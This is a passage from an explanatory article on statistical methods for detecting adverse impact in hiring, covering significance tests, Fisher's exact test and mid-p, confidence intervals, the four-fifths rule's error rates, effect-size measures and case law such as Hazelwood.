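The Court used the same footnote three months later in a case about teachers. The federal government had accused a suburban school district outside St. Louis of purposely avoiding Black teachers. After Title VII began covering public employers in 1972, the district hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The government compared these hires with teachers in the city and county of St. Louis combined, 15.4% of whom were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, and use the county's figure of 5.7%.

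In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Court compared the number of Black teachers hired with the number expected under each side's definition of the labour market. The government's definition gave an expected number of 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district's gave 23, and the shortfall was less than two. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labour market was right, and added that it didn't mean to suggest that precise calculations of significance were necessary.

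Justice Stevens, dissenting, reported a law clerk's calculation that random selection had only about a 5% likelihood of producing so large a disparity, even on the district's own figure. That is consistent with "less than two standard deviations". The shortfall is about 1.7 standard deviations. On the normal curve, about 4% of outcomes fall at least that far below the expected value, and about 8% fall at least that far from it in either direction. The clerk presumably counted only outcomes below the expected value.

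The number of standard deviations is z, so it converts directly into a p-value. Two standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.046, just below the conventional 0.05 cutoff, and three correspond to 0.0027. Requiring three instead of two therefore produces about a seventeenth as many false positives. Colosimo reports that many courts adopted two as the standard, as did the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP).

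The *Castaneda* formula doesn't suit an ordinary adverse impact analysis, because it compares one group's share of those chosen with a fixed share of a very large population. With applicant data, the people chosen are often a big part of the pool. In the 1,000-applicant example, group B makes up 40% of the applicants, so the formula gives a standard deviation of √(464 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 10.6 people, for the number selected from group B. The shortfall of 21.6 is then 2.05 standard deviations. The z-test gives 2.80 because it accounts for nearly half the pool being selected, which leaves less room for chance to vary the result. The two methods give nearly the same answer in *Hazelwood*, where the district hired 405 teachers from a market of more than 19,000.

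The two-sample calculation suits a case like *Teal*, where both groups' pass rates were known. *What Happened in Hazelwood* gives a standard error of 0.068 for the gap in pass rates, so the gap is nearly four standard errors wide. Connecticut had acknowledged that the examination had an adverse impact, and the Supreme Court's decision doesn't discuss significance.

### One side or two

A one-sided test counts only outcomes that are bad for group B, while a two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction. With the z-test, choosing one side halves the p-value and lowers the cut-off from 1.96 to 1.645, which makes a real disadvantage easier to detect.

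*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) favours a one-sided test, because a complainant alleges harm to a particular group and evidence that the group did unusually well could not support that claim. Morgan accepts that a one-sided test has more power but considers it inconsistent with Title VII, because enforcement agencies are also interested in cases where a minority group has the higher rate.

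One-sided tests also call for caution on statistical grounds. The Guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate as the reference group, so the analyst learns the direction of the gap from the data. A one-sided test at 0.05 in that direction would flag about 10% of neutral tools, because it would catch the most extreme 5% of chance results in each direction. A one-sided test makes sense only if the analyst names the group of concern before looking at the data.

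*What Happened in Hazelwood* doesn't treat the question as very important. It isn't very important for a gap of 2.80 standard errors, but the answer determines whether the gap of 1.7 standard errors in *Hazelwood* itself is significant.

### The continuity correction

Applicants come in whole numbers, but the normal curve is continuous. To allow for this, the analyst can reduce the difference between the actual and expected counts by half a person before computing z. This continuity correction hardly matters in the 1,000-applicant example, where it lowers the shortfall from 21.6 to 21.1 and z from 2.80 to 2.73. In the 30-applicant example, it lowers the shortfall from 1.33 to 0.83 and changes the p-values considerably.

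| Test on the 30-applicant example | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| z-test with continuity correction | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Fisher's exact test with mid-p | 0.17 | 0.35 |

On one side, the corrected z-test agrees with Fisher's test almost exactly. That was a good argument for the correction when Fisher's test meant an afternoon of arithmetic. Now that software computes it instantly, anyone who wants Fisher's answer can have it directly, and anyone who thinks Fisher's test too cautious has no reason to want the correction. (The two-sided figures differ because the normal curve is symmetrical and the distribution of selections isn't quite. Some statisticians prefer to double the one-sided value, which would give 0.52 for Fisher's test.)

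### Fixed or free totals

Fisher's test treats every total in the table as fixed. Each possible outcome has 20 people in group A, 10 in group B and 13 selections, and only the split of selections between the groups varies. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether that is the right comparison. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) describes three ways such a table can arise, which Mitratech summarizes.

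In the first case, the employer knows in advance how many people will apply from each group and how many will pass. A recruiter who takes the 13 highest-scoring applications out of 30 comes close to this. In the second, only one set of totals is fixed, as when an auditor feeds 500 men's résumés and 500 women's into a model and counts how many clear the cut-off. In the third, neither set is fixed. An employer who leaves a vacancy open for a month and passes everyone scoring above 60 can't know either set beforehand.

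Fisher's test fits only the first situation exactly, and Collins and Morris argue that selection data rarely match it. Even when an employer has ten candidates for three promotions, the ten are those who passed an earlier screen, which may have used the same criteria as the promotion.

Defenders of Fisher's test reply that they fix the totals because knowing that 13 of 30 people passed, for example, reveals almost nothing about whether the groups had equal chances. The analyst can therefore fix that number and look for evidence only in how the 13 are split between the groups. Morgan notes that the statistician G. J. Upton endorsed a test with free totals in 1982 but accepted Fisher's model ten years later.

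### Fisher's caution and the mid-p correction

The more practical complaint is that Fisher's test misses too many real gaps. With 13 selections from 30 applicants, only a handful of results are possible, and the p-value jumps from one to the next. The two-sided test is significant at 0.05 only if the number selected from group B is zero, one, or at least eight. Under the null hypothesis, those outcomes have a combined probability of 0.017. Statisticians call the test conservative because its false-positive rate here is 1.7% rather than the 5% an analyst would expect, and the lower rate reduces its power.

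The mid-p correction, which H. O. Lancaster proposed in 1949, adds half the probability of the actual result to the full probability of the other outcomes in the sum. In the 30-applicant example, it lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.44 to 0.35, still far above the 0.05 threshold. For some results near the threshold, the correction changes the conclusion. If the model had selected six of the 20 applicants in group A and seven of the ten in group B, Fisher's p-value would be 0.056 and the mid-p value 0.037.

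Because that result now counts as significant, the false-positive rate in this example rises from 1.7% to 5.6%, which is much nearer to 5% but slightly over it. The rate for Fisher's test never exceeds 5%, but that test is usually too strict. The analyst therefore has to choose between Fisher's test and one whose rate is closer to 5% but which is occasionally too lenient.

In *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, Biddle and Morris (2011) discuss the correction for adverse impact analysis. They note that Fisher's test had become widely used in that field, especially for small samples, while statisticians were growing concerned about its use by default. Mitratech argues for the correction more forcefully, citing the statistician Alan Agresti, who recommends mid-p even when the totals really are fixed. It argues that a legal standard of 0.05 calls for a test whose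 actual false-positive rate is 0.05. It also predicts that the uncorrected test would not survive a challenge under *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence, but concedes that it knows of no case in which anyone has brought one.

That prediction seems overdone. Under *Daubert*, courts consider a test's known or potential error rate, and statisticians know that the false-positive rate of Fisher's test stays below its stated significance level. The conservatism comes as much from the cut-off as from the test. As Mitratech itself acknowledges, the p-values are accurate under the test's assumptions, and the problem disappears if analysts report them without sorting results into significant and not significant. But courts and agencies like a fixed cut-off. Morgan quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that regulators must "proceed by rule", and expects them to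 keep the uncorrected test for small samples.

In the 1,000-applicant example, these choices matter little because every two-sided version described here gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.007. The versions diverge in small samples, but none works very well there. Collins and Morris compared the false-positive rates and power of several tests and found significance testing of limited value in small samples because the power was low. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, they also concluded that continued use of the ordinary z-test was "reasonably well justified". Adding a few more months of applicants will usually improve the analysis more than using a better test.

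### A confidence interval for the impact ratio

The tests described so far can show only whether the data are compatible with equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of 1. They can't show whether the ratio is above or below 0.80. For that, the analyst needs a confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data. Morris and Lobsenz proposed in 2000 reporting this interval with the impact ratio.

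The method uses the natural logarithm of the ratio because, in small samples, the logarithm follows a normal distribution more closely than the ratio does.

1. Take the logarithm of the impact ratio: ln(0.82) = −0.198.
2. Compute its standard error: √[(1 − pA)/(nA × pA) + (1 − pB)/(nB × pB)]. For the 1,000-applicant example this is √[0.50/300 + 0.59/164] = 0.0726.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.341 to −0.056.
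4. Convert back from logarithms, which gives an interval from 0.71 to 0.95.

This is a 95% interval: if the analyst repeated the study many times with new applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. It excludes 1, which agrees with the significant z-test, but it includes 0.80 and many values below it. The employer's ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule, yet the data are also compatible with a tool whose long-run ratio is 0.75. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 33,000 applicants for the whole interval to be above 0.80.

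For the 30-applicant example, the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.70, so the data are consistent with the tool selecting group B at about a fifth of group A's rate or at 1.7 times that rate. Reporting the interval is more honest than reporting "not significant", which a hurried reader may take to mean that the tool is fine.

A confidence interval can't make up for a lack of data. Morris and Lobsenz found that both their method and the test of the difference had low power at the 0.05 level, and suggested a looser cut-off or a one-sided test. The formula also fails when nobody from one group is selected, because zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count.

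*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* recommends a different interval except in small samples. It is calculated directly, without logarithms, as the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the 1,000-applicant example, this gives 0.70 to 0.94. The article tries both methods on income data from all 50 states, in 1,500 comparisons of Black and white households. The logarithmic method contradicted the test of the difference in 21 of them, all with small samples. The direct method never did, but it gave erratic results in small samples. In the 30-applicant example, its lower limit is −0.03, which is impossible for a ratio of two rates.

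The article prefers the direct method partly because it is more conservative, meaning slower to find a disparity. That is true in housing cases, where the usual measure is a ratio of rejection rates and the complainant needs the lower limit to be above 1. With a ratio of selection rates, the complainant needs the upper limit to be below 1, and the direct method always gives the lower value for that limit. It is then slightly quicker to find a disparity, so an employer's expert who chose it for its caution would be helping the complainant.

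Analysts should also avoid judging a gap by whether the separate confidence intervals for each group's rate overlap, a shortcut that some writers on fair-housing law suggest. In the 1,000-applicant example, group A's interval starts at 46.0% and group B's ends at 45.8%, so the gap between them is only 0.2 points, although the p-value is 0.005. If the model had selected four more people from group B, the intervals would overlap, but the z-test would still give a p-value of 0.013.

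### Everyone who applied, and a model that never varies

These tests treat the counts as partly the product of chance, and one can reasonably object to doing so for software. Given the same 1,000 applications, a typical screening model will select the same 464 people every time. The employer also has records for everyone who applied, so the nine-point gap is a full count and not an estimate from a sample. Asking whether it is significant looks a bit like asking whether an election result could be due to chance after officials have counted every vote.

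Versions of this dispute predate automated hiring and lending. In 1980 Richard Cohn rejected significance tests as a way of comparing groups on employment tests, and Shoben defended them in *In Defense of Disparate Impact Analysis Under Title VII*. *What Happened in Hazelwood* argues that a binomial test like the Court's is unsatisfactory on its own because many of its assumptions don't hold in employment. It prefers the 80% rule for deciding when an employer should have to explain itself. Applicants are not random draws, since they come because a friend mentioned the job or because it was advertised on one site and not another.

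One answer is that the complaint is usually about the practice, and the 1,000 applicants are evidence of how it will treat the people who apply next month. The p-value and the confidence interval then describe the uncertainty about how it will treat later applicants. This argument is convincing for a résumé screen that runs all year, but much less so for a promotion exam that an employer gives once to a fixed list of candidates.

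A p-value can also be interpreted without treating the applicants as a sample. Suppose the analyst keeps the model's 1,000 decisions fixed and randomly assigns the applicants to groups of 600 and 400. The two groups' selection rates will usually differ slightly, perhaps by three percentage points. A gap of nine points or more will appear in about one random split in 200. That proportion is the p-value for a nine-point gap, and Fisher's exact test is based on the same kind of random assignment. The reasoning holds even if the model always makes the same decision about the same applicant, because only the group labels change. A significant result means that real group membership matches the model's decisions much more closely than random labels would be likely to. It doesn't show that the gap will persist. If the dispute is only about how many people in this batch lost out, the counts are enough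 and no test is needed.

An analyst with access to a hiring model can reduce the role of chance by running it on last year's applications, or on another employer's, which isn't possible with a panel of interviewers. But those applicants may differ from the people who will apply. *What Happened in Hazelwood* cites the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which drew some 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. Similarly, a test on a million résumés from a job site could give a tiny p-value but the wrong impact ratio for the people who apply to one warehouse.

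## Whether 80 percent is the right cut-off

A committee chose 80% as a compromise, but such a cut-off can still work well, and researchers were testing it within a year of the Guidelines. They assumed a true selection rate for each group and calculated how often the four-fifths rule would give the wrong answer on data produced by those rates.

### False alarms in small pools

*Management Science* published two of these analyses together in 1979. In *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, Greenberg calculated false positives and false negatives for a range of true passing rates, with two groups and with three. Both kinds of error were often large. Greenberg concluded that the rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and flag a substantial share of procedures that give every group the same chance.

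If two groups of 50 people apply and everyone has a 50% chance of being selected, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about one time in four. With 500 people in each group, this happens about one time in 2,000. If the tool instead selects one group at a rate of 50% and the other at 37.5%, the true ratio is 0.75. With 50 people in each group, the observed ratio will still be 0.80 or higher about 40% of the time, and the tool will pass the four-fifths test.

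Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) assumes instead that the employer decides in advance how many people to select. This assumption, which Fisher's exact test shares, allows both error rates to be calculated exactly. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes Boardman's conclusions as similar to Greenberg's. The card-dealing table in the previous section gives the false-alarm rate for the 30-applicant example. A neutral tool that selects 13 people fails the four-fifths rule against one group or the other in 44% of deals.

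Employers usually hire in more than one step, and Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated a two-step process. They drew majority and minority applicants at random from identical score distributions, so any gap in selection rates was due to chance. They varied the share of minority applicants and used pools of 200, 400 and 2,000. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and selection rates of 30% or 10%, the process failed the four-fifths rule between 10% and 35% of the time. False alarms were a particular problem in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires.

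When the process failed the rule, Roth and colleagues applied a significance test, using Fisher's exact test for the two smaller pools and a chi-square test for the largest. This removed many of the false alarms, and they suggest that employers and agencies do the same.

A single-step version of their smallest pool has 200 applicants, of whom 24 (12%) are from the minority group. If the employer picks 20 applicants at random, it will pick 2.4 from the minority group on average. Picking two satisfies the four-fifths rule, but picking one or none violates it, and this happens by chance in 27% of draws. Also requiring a significant result on Fisher's test eliminates all of these false alarms, because even a draw with nobody from the minority group has a two-sided p-value of 0.14. But the p-value would be the same if the employer had deliberately rejected all 24, so the test can't detect discrimination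 against the minority group in a pool this small.

In a second simulation, Roth and colleagues gave the groups realistic differences in average scores. They found that an employer using a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview would violate the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Because the groups' chances of being hired really do differ, these violations aren't false alarms in Greenberg's sense. The second legal step is to determine whether the difference reflects what the job needs or an unfair test.

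### Real gaps that pass

Collecting more data makes false alarms rare, but it doesn't help the four-fifths rule detect real gaps when the true ratio is above 80%. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for one group and 42.5% for another, with 5,000 applicants in each. The true ratio is 0.85, so the tool will pass the rule more than 99% of the time. Yet on average, 375 fewer people from the second group will be selected than would be at the first group's rate, and the z-statistic for the difference in rates will usually be around 7.5.

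Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the definition of adverse impact. The rule is wrong here almost every time if adverse impact means any real difference in people's chances, the definition behind Greenberg's error rates, but right almost every time if adverse impact begins at a ratio of 0.80. Part of the dispute over error rates is therefore about what the rule should detect, which no simulation can settle.

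As the background-check example in the second section showed, the size of the gap that the rule allows also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its gap is 17 percentage points, compared with half a point for the first. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first employer poses the more serious threat to equal opportunity, but they add that one would need to know more about the jobs and the procedures before calling either result wrong.

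Tobia (2017), in *Disparate Statistics*, works out the largest gap in hiring rates between groups that the rule permits. The gap can be four percentage points if an employer hires 20% of the favoured group, and 19 points if it hires 95%.

When an employer selects on a score, the effect follows from the shape of the score distributions. Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, define a test's expected adverse impact as the share of one group that scores above the cut-off divided by the share of the other group that does. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, raising the cut-off shrinks both shares, but the lower-scoring group's share shrinks faster. This is why the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.42 in the table of cut-offs in the second section. Aguinis and Smith built an online calculator so that employers could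 estimate the ratio before using a test.

Significance tests also depend on selectivity. Raghavan and Kim note that detecting a five-point gap takes less data when the rates are 0.1% and 5.1% than when they are 50% and 55%. By the z-test formula, it takes about a tenth as many applicants. In their hiring example, the z-test reverses the results of the four-fifths rule. The gap at the employer that passes the rule would be significant with about 40 applicants in each group, while the gap at the employer that fails it would need about 5,300.

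### Being big and being bad

In 1978, Shoben proposed replacing the four-fifths rule with a significance test, a proposal Cascio and Aguinis summarize in a review of selection research. Shoben called the rule "ill-conceived" because it ignores the number of applicants and the absolute difference between the rates, and argued that a significance test would account for both.

The test, however, combines them into a single number. In the 100,000-applicant example, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points, so z is 3.1 and the p-value is about 0.002. In the 1,000-applicant example, z is 2.8. By significance alone, the one-point gap looks more serious than the nine-point gap.

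*Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies* (Jacobs, Murphy and Silva, 2013) reports simulations in which the size of an organization or its applicant pool affected a finding of adverse impact more than how much the organization's procedures actually discriminated.

One hypothetical employer has 100 applicants, half from each group, and a hiring tool with true selection rates of 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70. The z-test will find a significant gap about a third of the time. Another employer has 5,000 applicants, also split evenly, and a tool with true rates of 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90. The test will find a significant gap about 94% of the time. The second employer has more reason to worry about a legal challenge, although its tool puts applicants at a smaller disadvantage.

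Software makes very large pools more common, because a vendor can combine the decisions of many clients. Scherer, King and Mrkonich argue in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that significance tests have little practical value with data on this scale and that courts should use flexible tests of reasonableness instead. They also say the Guidelines hedge the four-fifths rule "to the point of meaninglessness". But an employer choosing a screening tool wants to know in advance whether its results will pass, and it can't know that under a test of reasonableness.

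Mistakes in the records are another reason to be careful with a tiny p-value. In the 100,000-applicant example, suppose that 800 of group B's rejections were duplicate applications. Without them, B's rate is 19,600 of 39,200, or exactly 50%, and the gap disappears. An error in 2% of one group's records could produce the whole result. The p-value doesn't account for such errors, because it measures only chance. An error of that size would leave most of the nine-point gap in the 1,000-applicant example.

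Still, a small gap in a large pool isn't necessarily trivial. If the records are right, this one cost group B 400 selections.

### Measuring the size of a gap

If neither a ratio nor a p-value is enough, the analyst needs another way to judge whether a gap matters. According to Ruland's *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*, the Labor Department's OFCCP defined practical significance as whether a disparity reflects "meaningful harm to the disfavored group". The agency cited a 2017 chapter by Fred Oswald, Eric Dunleavy and Amy Shaw, *Measuring Practical Significance in Adverse Impact Analysis*. Tobia cites the same chapter for a list of American Statistical Association principles, including that nobody should base a decision solely on whether a p-value passes a cut-off.

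Analysts have several measures of size to choose from. In the 1,000-applicant example they work out as follows.

- The difference in rates is 50% − 41%, or nine percentage points.
- The odds ratio compares selected-to-rejected odds. Group B's odds are 164 ÷ 236 = 0.69 and group A's are 300 ÷ 300 = 1, so the odds ratio is 0.69.
- Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the difference between the two rates after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The formula is h = 2 × arcsin(√pA) − 2 × arcsin(√pB), with angles in radians, which gives 1.571 − 1.390 = 0.18.
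- Phi is the correlation between group membership and selection. It equals z divided by the square root of the number of applicants, or 2.80 ÷ 31.6 = 0.09.
- The shortfall against the overall selection rate, as in the chi-square test, is 21.6 people.

| Measure | 30 applicants | 1,000 applicants | 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Difference in rates | 20 points | 9 points | 1 point |
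| Odds ratio | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's h | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Phi | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shortfall against overall rate | 1.3 people | 21.6 people | 240 people |

Every measure except the shortfall puts the three examples in the same order, but only because group A's rate is 50% in all three. The choice of measure does matter for Raghavan and Kim's two employers. The selective employer looks worse on the impact ratio (0.75 against 0.81), while the less selective one looks worse on the other measures. The less selective employer has an odds ratio of 0.30, against 0.75 for the selective one, and a Cohen's h of 0.45, against 0.04.

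The odds ratio has one clear advantage over the impact ratio, because counting rejections instead of selections only inverts it. In the 1,000-applicant example it is 0.69 for selection and 1 ÷ 0.69, or 1.44, for rejection. But people find odds hard to interpret, and many will read 0.69 as meaning that group B's selection rate is 69% of group A's, when it is 82%. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* cites an epidemiology review that favors a ratio of rates unless the outcome is rare. When the outcome is rare, the two ratios are nearly equal.

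Jacob Cohen also suggested calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and put the corresponding values of phi at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. By these benchmarks, the gap in the 1,000-applicant example falls short of small. But Cohen offered them for behavioural research in general, and they don't vary with what is at stake. A nine-point gap in who gets a job interview may matter much more than the same gap in who clicks on an advertisement.

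Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, nevertheless argue that a gap shouldn't count as evidence of adverse impact when measures like these are small, whatever the significance test finds. They recommend using the standardized difference between groups or the percentage of variance explained. This would exclude the gap in the 100,000-applicant example, but it might also exclude much larger ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of variance explained is phi squared, which is 0.8% in the 1,000-applicant example. For the written examination in *Teal*, it is under 5%, even though 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed.

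The variance explained also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If group B made up 4% of the 1,000 applicants instead of 40%, with the same selection rates of 50% and 41%, group membership would explain about 0.1% of the variance, even though each member of group B would face the same disadvantage as before. A cut-off based on this measure would give the least protection to the smallest minorities, which is hard to reconcile with a law against discrimination.

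In 2020 the OFCCP began requiring statistical significance first, then looking at both the impact ratio and the difference in selection rates. An impact ratio of 0.80 or more made a finding of practical significance unlikely, a ratio between 0.70 and 0.80 made it likely, and anything lower made it very likely. For the difference in rates, the agency was unlikely to act on a gap of two percentage points or less, likely to act on two to five points, and very likely to act on more than five. It meant the second scale for employers with low selection rates, where a low ratio can affect very few people. That scale would help the employer that hired 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, since its gap is only half a point. But the two scales conflict in the 1,000-applicant example, where the ratio of 0.82 falls under "unlikely" and the nine-point difference falls under "very likely". The agency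 would have had to decide that case on its facts, as it reserved the right to do.

Roth and colleagues describe an even simpler check, the one-person rule, which compares the number of people selected from a group with the number expected. A count of people is easy to understand and describes the harm more directly than a correlation does. It can't be the only measure, because almost any gap in selection rates will produce a large shortfall at a large enough employer.

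### Whether a small gap should count at all

Tobia rejects the search for a minimum size of disparity, at least at the first legal step. Tobia argues that courts use "practical significance" for two different inquiries and confuse them. One is about confidence, or how strongly the evidence supports a real disparity, and the other is about magnitude, or whether the disparity is large enough to deserve the court's attention. Tobia accepts confidence inquiries at every step but would allow magnitude inquiries only when the employer defends its practice. The employer would then have to show that the practice is useful enough to justify the harm.

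Much of the argument rests on the wording of Title VII, which requires a complainant to show that a practice "causes a disparate impact", without specifying how large the impact must be. Tobia also objects that a judge who decides which gaps are big enough is deciding how much a group's disadvantage matters, and that judges will disagree. One federal appeals court called a gap of 4.5 percentage points trivial when the employer selected 95% of applicants. Tobia asks whether the gap would still be trivial if the employer selected 80%, or 30%.

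The size of a gap matters in a confidence inquiry because, other things being equal, a large gap is better evidence of a real disparity than a small one. Tobia justifies the four-fifths rule on this basis, as a shortcut for recognizing clear cases. A ratio below 0.80 can help establish a case, provided the sample isn't tiny, but a ratio above 0.80 should lead to closer scrutiny and never to automatic dismissal.

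That reading is attractive but doesn't fit the sources perfectly. Section 4D uses four-fifths as a minimum, though a flexible one, and the word "substantially" appears in both the Guidelines' definition of adverse impact and *Griggs*. The appeals courts are divided on the question.

Critics of Tobia's position fear many lawsuits over trivial differences. Tobia replies that they underestimate how hard it is to show statistical significance. The test is hard to pass with 200 applicants, but with 100,000 it screens out very little. The reply is therefore weakest for the large employers and software vendors most likely to face a case about a one-point gap.

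Peresie (2009), in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination*, takes the view that Tobia opposes. Peresie argues that the significance test shows that the practice probably caused the disparity, while the four-fifths rule shows that the disparity is large enough to matter. On this view, courts are wrong to treat the two as alternatives and should require a single standard that combines them. The causal claim is too strong, because a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but can't separate the practice from other causes, such as a difference in experience between the groups. Peresie acknowledges that setting the parameters of the combined standard is a policy decision about who should bear the risk of error.

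### What can be said for the rule

The four-fifths rule has survived all this for reasons its critics sometimes overlook. A personnel manager can easily explain the result to a colleague. The rule also has a single formula, whereas there are several significance tests, which gives a determined expert some room to choose the one with the most favorable result.

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a disparity, so an employer with a ratio of 0.98 won't fail just because it has many applicants. For a company monitoring its own hiring, a drift in the ratio from 0.95 to 0.85 over two years is useful to know about, whereas a p-value could fall over the same period just because the company grew.

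The best defence of the 80 percent cut-off is that the agencies meant it as a guide to enforcement priorities and, as Raghavan and Kim point out, disclaimed its use for resolving individual complaints. An agency that can investigate only a few employers needs a quick way to choose them. If a third of the employers it flags turn out to have broken no law, the agency has wasted some time and those employers have had to send in some records. The same error rate would be intolerable in a rule that decided who had broken the law. The false alarms that Roth and colleagues describe are serious mainly because people have used the ratio for more than it was designed to do.

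None of this shows that the cut-off should be 80%. The alternatives before the California committee were 70% and 90%. The table gives rough estimates of how each would have worked, assuming 100 applicants in each of two groups and a 50% chance of selection for the favoured group.

| Cut-off for the impact ratio | Neutral tools that fail | Tools with a true ratio of 0.75 that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 1% | about a third |
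| 0.80 | about 12% | about 65% |
| 0.90 | about 45% | about 87% |

At this pool size, 0.80 looks like a tolerable compromise, which may be all the committee intended. With ten times as many applicants, a cut-off of 0.90 would flag only about 2% of neutral tools and catch nearly every tool with a ratio of 0.75. With 15 applicants in each group, even a cut-off of 0.70 would produce many false alarms. The main statistical objection to a fixed ratio is that none suits every pool.

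### Ratio, test, both or either

An agency or court can use the ratio alone, use the significance test alone, act only if an employer fails both, or act if the employer fails either one. Peresie argues for requiring both. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, Ramona Paetzold and Steven Willborn argued in 2011 that failing either should be enough, because the 20% margin in the ratio already allows for chance. *Statistical Approaches* objects that a ratio below 0.80 isn't necessarily statistically significant, as the 30-applicant example shows.

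The table gives the chance that each of the four approaches would flag a tool if the selection rates in the three shared examples were the tools' true long-run rates. Each example is paired with a neutral tool that selects half of all applicants, except in the 30-applicant pool, where it selects 13. The significance tests are Fisher's test in the smallest pool and the z-test in the others, both at the 0.05 level. A flag on a neutral tool is a false alarm whichever group it favours. For the other tools, only a flag on group B's behalf counts.

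| Pool and tool | Ratio alone | Test alone | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 applicants, neutral | 44% | 2% | 2% | 44% |
| 30 applicants, true ratio 0.60 | 68% | 11% | 11% | 68% |
| 1,000 applicants, neutral | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 applicants, true ratio 0.82 | 37% | 80% | 37% | 80% |
| 100,000 applicants, neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 100,000 applicants, true ratio 0.98 | 0% | 87% | 0% | 87% |

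Requiring both tests is the same as using the significance test alone in the smallest pool, because any result extreme enough to be significant also fails the ratio, and the same as using the ratio alone in the two larger pools. Accepting either test is the same as using the ratio alone in the smallest pool and the significance test alone in the larger two. Requiring both therefore protects employers of every size, but it misses 89% of cases like the one in the second row, where the tool selects group B at three-fifths of group A's rate. Accepting either protects applicants, but it flags nearly half of the neutral tools in very small pools and most of the one-point gaps in very large ones.

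The significance test is harder to meet than the four-fifths rule when the applicant pool is below a certain size, which depends on how selective the employer is. If an employer selects half of the favoured group, an impact ratio of exactly 0.80 becomes statistically significant at about 380 applicants, split evenly between two groups. The threshold falls to about 75 applicants if the employer selects nine-tenths of the favoured group, and rises to about 3,150 if it selects a tenth. Many employers that use résumé screeners are selective and have a few hundred applicants for a job, so for them the result under a combined standard would usually depend on the significance test, which has low power.

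Murphy and Jacobs, whom Tobia quotes, suggest a stricter way to combine effect size and statistical significance. Minimum-effect tests replace the usual null hypothesis of no difference with the hypothesis that the difference is no larger than some negligible amount. One version would require the whole confidence interval for the impact ratio to lie below 0.80. This applies the four-fifths rule to the tool's true ratio, not the ratio in one batch of applicants, and keeps a trivial gap from counting as a finding just because the pool is large. But it needs a lot of data. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 35% of another, equal-sized group, the ordinary z-test is significant with about 170 applicants in total, while the whole interval lies below 0.80 only with about 1,230.

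*Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) notes the disadvantages of using the four-fifths rule and the z-test, separately or together, and proposes a Bayesian approach. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each possible selection rate, updates these probabilities with the data, and then calculates how likely the true ratio is to be below 0.80. If the analyst first treats every selection rate as equally likely, the probability is about 36% in the 1,000-applicant example, about two in three in the 30-applicant example, and practically zero in the 100,000-applicant example. A judge who wants to know whether the tool breaches the four-fifths line would probably find these figures more useful than a p-value. However, the two sides in a lawsuit are unlikely to agree on the starting assumption, which affects the answer most when there are few applicants.

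## Testing many jobs and many groups

One vendor's model may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs at dozens of employers. If an analyst tests each job separately, many of the tests will have too few applicants to detect a gap in selection rates. Combining the jobs gives a much larger sample, but it can produce a gap that exists in none of the jobs or hide one that exists in several.

Federal guidance allows both approaches. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* tell employers to determine adverse impact for each job. But when one employer's numbers are too small to rely on, section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines lets the agencies consider results from the same procedure elsewhere. It doesn't explain how to combine the results.

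### A gap that no job has

Suppose the people in the 1,000-applicant example were applying for two different jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 240 of 400 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job Y | 60 of 200 (30%) | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 0.99 |
| Both jobs | 300 of 600 (50%) | 164 of 400 (41%) | 0.82 |

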